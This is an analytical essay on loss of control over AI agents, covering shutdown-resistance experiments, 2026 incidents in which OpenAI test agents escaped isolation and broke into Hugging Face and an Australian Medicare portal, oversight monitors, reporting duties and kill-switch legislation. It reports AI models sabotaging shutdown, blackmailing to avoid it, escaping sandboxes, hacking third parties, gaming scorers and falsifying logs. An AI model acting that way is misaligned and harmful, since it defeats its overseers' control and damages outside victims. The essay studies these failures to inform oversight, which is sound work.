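Unlike the paperclip AI, which has a single fixed goal, a programming agent gets a new job in every session, and it isn't clear that the model behind it has any goal that lasts from one session to the next. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the claim that models preserve themselves as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true.

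The review's main criticism is that researchers staged crises that invited the behaviour. In one test, which Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to the review, this kind of scenario made a harmful act the model's only way to preserve its goal, so the model may have been solving the problem it was set, or playing a role.

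Training can give a model a lasting preference for staying on. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on examples that treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In 36 test conversations about matters such as shutdown and replacement, the most direct version of this training produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour. The researchers instilled the preference deliberately, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training. An earlier study by Perez and colleagues (2023) is more relevant there. It found that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). But those were answers to a questionnaire, and a stated preference may not predict what an agent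 does.

A goal doesn't need to last beyond one session to give an AI a reason to avoid being shut down. An agent given a new task every morning could work out each time that staying on would help it finish. But if its goals come from the prompt, the prompt can also include an instruction that stopping when told to takes priority over the task. That instruction might be much less dependable if training has fixed a conflicting goal in the weights.

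### Tests of whether models accept shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested whether AI models obey an instruction to allow themselves to be shut down. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems. After the third, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. In one version of the test, the model was also told to allow the shutdown. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, three OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown despite this instruction: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied when given the instruction. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that without it, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

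A larger version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues covered 13 models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that shutdown came before the current task, and to 2% when it was told that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other". Thorstad notes that the experiment used one harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model.

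The interpretability team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports the team's similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each wording. The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. Gemini complied in 7% of runs without advance instructions, in 84% when told beforehand to accept shutdown, and in 100% when told clearly that shutdown took precedence and how to comply. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

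These results are strong evidence against a strong wish to survive, at least in this test. In its written reasoning, Gemini also often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. But confusion doesn't fully explain what happened. The models pursued a task, noticed that shutdown would interrupt it, and in many runs tried to get around the interruption. This is a small-scale example of what the argument about intermediate goals predicts. Clear wording fixed the problem here, but Palisade's own clarified wording fixed it only partly, and an operator can't write a clear rule for every conflict in advance.

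The newest test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), used much more varied work. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents partway through software tasks and looked at what a model did next. The model could check that the request really came from its operator. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on a set of bug fixes, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

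There are large differences behind the averages. The table gives results for the command-line tasks, including runs without the check and runs where the researchers hid a fake request in a file or query result that the model read.

| Model | Failed to comply, check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
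| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A stranger can halt a model that stops for anyone as easily as its operator can. Without a way to verify who sent a stop order, Gemini obeyed both genuine and fake orders, while Qwen obeyed neither. Fable 5's failures to stop almost disappeared once it could verify the sender, which suggests that it had failed because it could not tell whether the orders were genuine.

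Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Other failures look more like clerical errors, where the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. The wording of the stop order also mattered. When one order mentioned a nearly exhausted budget, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

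In most failures on the bug fixes and command-line tasks, the model kept issuing commands without refusing anything, so a supervisor who watches only for refusals would miss them. Qwen's failure rate was 0.9% on the bug fixes and 11.7% on the command-line tasks, so a lesson about stopping doesn't carry over between kinds of work as reliably as Thorstad's snake example suggests.

Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models issued, and a developer who shuts down the servers doesn't need the model's agreement, so the results don't mean that 11.7% of Qwen agents would be impossible to stop. Cooperation matters when an operator relies on a typed request, or when an agent can reach the machinery that would stop it. The researchers tested only goals that came from the task. They also tested only what a model does after the request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into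 never sending one would count as fully compliant.

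## Do the people with the levers find out in time?

Biyani and colleagues began each trial by asking a model to stop. Outside a laboratory, nobody asks until they notice a problem, and the agent usually knows more about what it is doing than the people who could stop it.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied this difficulty in ordinary organisations. Their paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A minister who signs whatever her officials put in front of her has formal authority, but the officials have real authority. She can refuse at any time but doesn't know enough to tell when she should.

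### What it costs to be uninformed

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. The superior finds out what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project that is best for her, which is worth B. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. With probability a, his favourite is also hers, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Leaving out the effort of becoming informed, the superior can expect

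E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B.

Suppose E is 0.1, e is 0.9 and B is 10. The subordinate then decides in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, although the superior could overrule him in all of them. Her payoff depends heavily on whether they want the same thing:

- if a = 0.8: 1 + 0.81 × 8 = 7.48
- if a = 0.2: 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62.

If she raises her own chance of being informed from 0.1 to 0.5, she gains about 1.1 when she can rely on the subordinate to share her aims, and about three times as much (3.3) when she can't.

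The formula understates the risk for some uses of AI, because the worst result of a disagreement is zero. Suppose instead that a project she would have rejected gives her −20. When a is 0.2, accepting every proposal gives her 1 + 0.81 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20) = −10.34 on average. Refusing whatever she doesn't understand is better, since it gives her 1, but then she gets almost no use out of the subordinate.

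A developer can't keep track of its agents when they act faster than its staff can read. A state has a similar problem with developers, which know far more about their own systems than any regulator does. In the summer of 2026, each of these gaps in knowledge delayed the response to a break-in.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a weakness in software into a working attack. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they could all install software from the same server, which ran Artifactory. They learned to leave each other messages there, and later to reach the internet through it. The technical report OpenAI published in August gives a timeline in UTC.

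| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert led OpenAI's responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
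| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI's report records no response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
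| 20 July | | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies made the connection |

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to a summary of the company's timeline on Philipp Dubach's website. That was about two days after one of its machines first returned internal data to an agent. Hugging Face told the public five days after the break-in. OpenAI took eight and a half days to begin stopping the tests, and nine to learn that its own agents were the attackers. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines.

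OpenAI had the right to stop the agents throughout, and its staff could begin within hours of deciding to. Completing the shutdown took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI also had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company failed to act on several of them, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the people who investigated it understood that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and the significance of its messages were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident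 response. So there was also an information gap inside the company, between the people who had seen the behaviour and those with the authority to treat it as an emergency.

The response finally began because agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. The alert of 19 July had no visible connection to Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked only other companies' computers, OpenAI might have had to wait for a victim to trace the attack back to it.

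Hugging Face had the opposite problem. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that it knew a good deal about what the intruders had done but almost nothing about who they were. The disclosure suggested that they might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or on an open-weight model without any. In fact, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that its developer was testing. Hugging Face had informed the police, but OpenAI's search of its own files led to the answer.

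#### When the agents' aims parted from OpenAI's

The formula treats a as a fixed number, but how far these agents wanted what OpenAI wanted seems to have depended on the task. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An agent's aim largely coincided with its developer's while it could succeed honestly, but it was more likely to look for a way to cheat when it couldn't. A developer that judged its agents by their conduct on solvable tasks would have thought them more trustworthy than they were.

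Finding out what had happened also took a lot of work. OpenAI brought in three investigators, two from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. At one a minute, a person would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to read them all. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

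Even after all that reading, the agents' motive is still disputed. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Hiding the solutions better would deter agents looking for answers, but not agents that had already worked out the answers and wanted to know whether the scorer would catch them cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of these agents were in the second group.

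### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody in either organisation noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it got the server to carry out its instructions, which let it read internal program files and create a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient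 records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. The company started that review after the Hugging Face incident, so it might never have found the Australian case if its agents had not attacked someone who noticed. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

The email went to a public address for security tips. Staff read it about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking the claim after the weekend. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in on 19 September. Albanese told the public on 24 September.

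| Time from the break-in until | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The victim noticed by itself | About 2 days | It never did |
| The developer knew | 9 days | 54 days |
| The developer told the victim | 9 days | 83 days |
| Someone closed the way in or stopped the agents | 2 days (victim), 8½ days (developer) | 88 days |
| The public knew of a break-in | 5 days | 97 days |
| The public knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 10 days | 97 days |

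Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days to the notice, one more than the table, because it starts from 18 June, the date in the United States.

Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and OpenAI later agreed that it should have handled its response better. That delay made up only 29 of the 88 days before the portal went offline. For the first 54 days, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known there was anything to report, and the agency took the last five or so to find the email, confirm the weakness and act. The state also failed to detect the intrusion on its own computers, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why.

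OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the agency had to check the claim anyway, and could have taken the portal offline while it did so.

Services Australia handled the incident much as OpenAI had in June. It classed the incident as low-impact and treated it as a software fault to repair. On 19 September, a ministerial adviser asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. Its head of information security said it had not, because it had first focused on verifying the weakness and limiting the damage. That order of work was sensible for an ordinary break-in, but it left out the people best placed to ask whether the same agent had been anywhere else.

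Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the break-in before they were ready, and the same security chief planned to seek an agreement that the company would publish nothing without the government's consent. A government that learns more from developers doesn't necessarily tell voters.

### Finding out who is responsible

In both cases, the developer eventually admitted what its agents had done. A government facing a larger attack might not have that help. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which tested how officials would respond. The report came out in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face attack.

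RAND ran the exercise four times. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials that prepares major security decisions for the president. They faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, though they could not be sure that AI was behind it. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

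The participants' most pressing need became attribution, or establishing who was behind the attack. They favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. For example, the president might want to threaten China with retaliation if it had launched the attack. But if a rogue AI was responsible, the president would probably need China's help to find the AI's copies, and a threat would make that help less likely.

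Finding out who is responsible before responding could be worth some delay. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 60% chance that a rogue AI is responsible and a 40% chance that a hostile state is, and that the right response has a value of 10 and the wrong one a value of −10. Responding at once as if it were a rogue AI has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Finding out first gives 10 minus any damage done in the meantime, so waiting is better if that damage is less than 8.

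If a rogue AI is copying itself, the delay could do more harm than that, because there may be no good way to stop it once it has spread, as Vermeer concluded. Many participants in the exercise thought an effective response might already be nearly impossible because the agents in the scenario had spread so far. Responders who wait until they are certain might then find the right answer too late to act on it.

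Defenders can take some steps without knowing who the attacker is. Hugging Face closed the weakness the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials while it still didn't know whose agents they were. Such steps give defenders time to find out who is responsible, but only the agents' operator, or someone with power over the operator's computers, can stop the agents from attacking someone else.

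RAND's participants wanted three things in place before a crisis: fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that can withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan. Four runs of one scenario can't predict what a real committee would do, but they suggest that officials with formal authority over very powerful levers would hesitate to use them without knowing who was responsible.

Hugging Face's experience supports the request for fast analysis. It used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and says they did in hours what would usually take days. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. A rule that prevented everyone from using such models would have slowed this investigation, unless developers had first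 arranged access for defenders.

### Faster alarms

OpenAI is extending a system in which AI models monitor other models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and its new rule allows another 30 minutes to dismiss an alarm. The total of about an hour would be faster than the response in July. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys at 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert. Under the new rule, staff should have paused the activity by about 12:33.

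OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly for days. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident whose details it already knew, and the same monitoring may miss a different attack. More warning would also not have been enough by itself, since nobody stopped the test after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Making a pause the default may therefore matter more than the extra warning.

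Whether staff keep to the rule will depend on how often the alarm is false. Suppose a company runs a million agents, of which ten do something dangerous. Its monitor catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless agent in a thousand. The monitor will raise about 1,010 alarms, of which only about ten are real. Checking them all at half an hour each would take staff about 505 hours. People tend to stop investigating alarms carefully when 99 in 100 are false, so on-call staff might dismiss a real one within the time limit. These numbers are only an illustration, but any company that runs a very large number of agents faces the same problem if dangerous behaviour is rare.

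The monitors also have to see what the agents are doing. Agents in the ExploitGym tests studied how to alter their own records because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, all on a small scale, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

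The models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer, which helped the investigators. But developers report that their newest models' reasoning is harder to monitor.

### Duties to report

A state can learn more about incidents by requiring developers to report them. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He explained that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also said OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

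So far OpenAI's public reporting follows its own voluntary framework, which it published on 16 September with reports of six incidents that did not include the Medicare case. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Some delay in publishing is sensible, because announcing a weakness before anyone has repaired it helps other attackers, but this does not justify delaying a private warning to the victim.

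A legal deadline would have helped only a little in the Medicare case. If the law had required OpenAI to notify the government within three days of discovering the break-in, the email would have arrived on day 57 instead of day 83. No deadline could have removed the first 54 days, because OpenAI hadn't yet found the break-in. A deadline also wouldn't have made Services Australia check the inbox more often. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff looked at it once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A staffed emergency contact would have saved at least a day and a half, probably at little cost.

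A duty to report incidents only once they are discovered also gives companies a reason to discover fewer of them. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through an enormous search that, as far as is known, no law required. Another company that expected fines and a parliamentary hearing might search less thoroughly. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled similarly makes less effort to become informed. A state could reduce the problem by requiring the search as well as the report, or by penalising concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. It would then need some way to check that the company had really searched.

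OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) offers to help work out how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. The company knows things about its systems that the government needs to write good rules. But it also has an interest in what those rules require, so the government would be relying on regulatory advice from a company it is trying to regulate.

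### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Another remedy is to let outsiders see a developer's records. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is a useful trial of this. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received more than a thousand transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, noticed gaps in the data and got OpenAI to provide more. A regulator working only from the company's published report could not have done this.

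They began work nine days after OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers, too late to shorten the attack, though they could still explain it. The terms of their access excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew in May and June, and it has an obvious interest in how that account reads.

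OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms they had worked under. The investigators say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

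METR has since argued for independent investigations that go further, including by examining whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address it. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A full investigation would be fast enough to help improve the next model, but much too slow to stop an attack that lasts two days.

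Evaluators with permanent access could find out sooner. If one had been following OpenAI's tests in June, the alert on the 27th would have reached somebody with no stake in finishing the tests. That person would still have had to recognise what the messages between agents meant, which OpenAI's own leaders did not. Even then, the evaluator would have had no formal authority. If the company declined to stop the test, the evaluator could have helped only by telling somebody with the power to order a stop, and a confidentiality agreement might have forbidden that.

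## Who can order a stop, and will they?

Late in the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended two frontier models for everyone in response to a US Commerce Department order to keep them away from foreign nationals. The company had released both models three days earlier. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

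### The export controls of June 2026

The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. These controls let the government require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad. They also cover *deemed exports*, in which someone gives the technology to a foreigner inside the United States. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the letter that later ended the restrictions mentions both kinds of export. A Canadian engineer therefore lost the right to use the models whether she was in Toronto or San Francisco, even if she worked for Anthropic.

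Americans did not lose that right. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), tells developers to consider whether they need such checks. If they add them, the same order would leave a model running for every American customer. That might satisfy an official worried about foreign spies, but it would do little about a rogue AI.

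The government gave no details of its security concern, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak came from a report by Amazon researchers. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) adds that the report made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5.

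Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. It also says several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic has an interest in its version, but it names the models it tested, so other people can check the claim.

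The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

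The June order is good evidence that a government can get a model offline quickly when the developer cooperates, but it was a very easy case. Anthropic still controlled access to the weights, customers had used the models for only three days, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The government wanted to keep certain people away from a model, and the model did nothing to prevent that.

Sometimes a request is enough. In the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Requests are quick and flexible, but a company can decline them, and nobody can challenge them in court.

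### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, partly because of the June controls. The Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and the sponsors wanted to give the government a clear power instead.

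A 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two tests for coverage, and both must be met. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Taken literally, the revenue test would exclude every new model. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic had not released it, so the bill would not have covered it in June 2026. A court might instead decide that the "technology" is the whole Claude family. The Homeland Security secretary could also fix the definition, which the bill requires the department to update every year.

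A company that met both tests would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The secretary would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. None of these measures would work on weights that someone outside the company had already downloaded.

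The Homeland Security secretary could order a company to use these means after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. He would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. He could also act before a disaster if a system sabotaged a shutdown order, hid an action from a monitor, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that deletes a test to make its code pass is arguably pursuing such a goal, so a lot would depend on the secretary's judgement.

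The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense, because researchers should not have to fear a government order whenever they provoke a model into resisting shutdown. But the exclusion probably also covers the break-in that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach of Hugging Face began inside a test involving an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Congress should settle this in the text, because a secretary with hours to decide shouldn't have to guess how a court would read it.

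The June jailbreak doesn't clearly meet the bill's conditions for an order either. A model that obeys a user who has got around its safeguards isn't obviously pursuing an unintended goal, and Amazon's work might count as structured testing. Lieu's office nevertheless says the bill addresses the problems behind both incidents.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so these reports would rarely help officials stop one in progress.

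Once the secretary issued an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials could then inspect its premises or data to check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if he did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request to reconsider would not suspend the order. That is the right choice for emergencies, though a company could lose several days of business to a mistaken order before anyone reviewed it.

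Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

### Other powers to stop a model

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers that sell advanced models in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky did. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

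The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further in one respect. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI *development* if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could use this power before a model's release and before any harm occurred. But the threshold is high, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not meet it. Such an attack might also fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act because it is too much like a test.

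The European Commission already has a comparable power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a model goes on the market, a gap similar to the one in Lieu's bill. A withdrawal would also affect only the European market, so an American company could keep running the model at home.

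| Measure | Who can order a stop | Condition | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | A security risk from foreign access | In force, though the June order has ended |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Introduced, in a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own decision | Not passed, after Paul's objection |
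| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced, under revision |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of duties or a serious risk in Europe | In force |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he will have more influence because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party will control both chambers. Trahan's outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, published on 19 November, would let states keep their own stricter rules, but a week later she had not released the new text. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress still has no clear consensus on which of these ideas should become law.

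### Three objections to a mandatory switch

An attacker who got hold of a developer's shutdown controls could cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids the worst version of this problem. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that it creates no universal switch and gives Homeland Security no access to company servers. The secretary would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out. Staff would still need a way to recognise a forged order, and the company would have to guard its own switch. But a developer can already shut down its models, so the bill would add less risk than it might seem.

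Paul objected that an open-ended mandate would reach far into the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy conceded that his bill was imperfect but called it necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. Lieu's revenue test would spare nearly all makers of medical software from having to build anything, but an order to stop a large model would still affect their customers, because it would also stop the prescription software built on that model. The bill partly addresses this by telling the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when he writes the rules, but a hospital would still need another way to check prescriptions while the model was stopped.

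The remaining objection is that a government could misuse the power to stop a model. Anthropic's relations with the government had broken down earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI* (2026). There is no evidence that the June controls were a punishment, but because the government gave no details when it imposed them, outsiders could not rule that out at the time.

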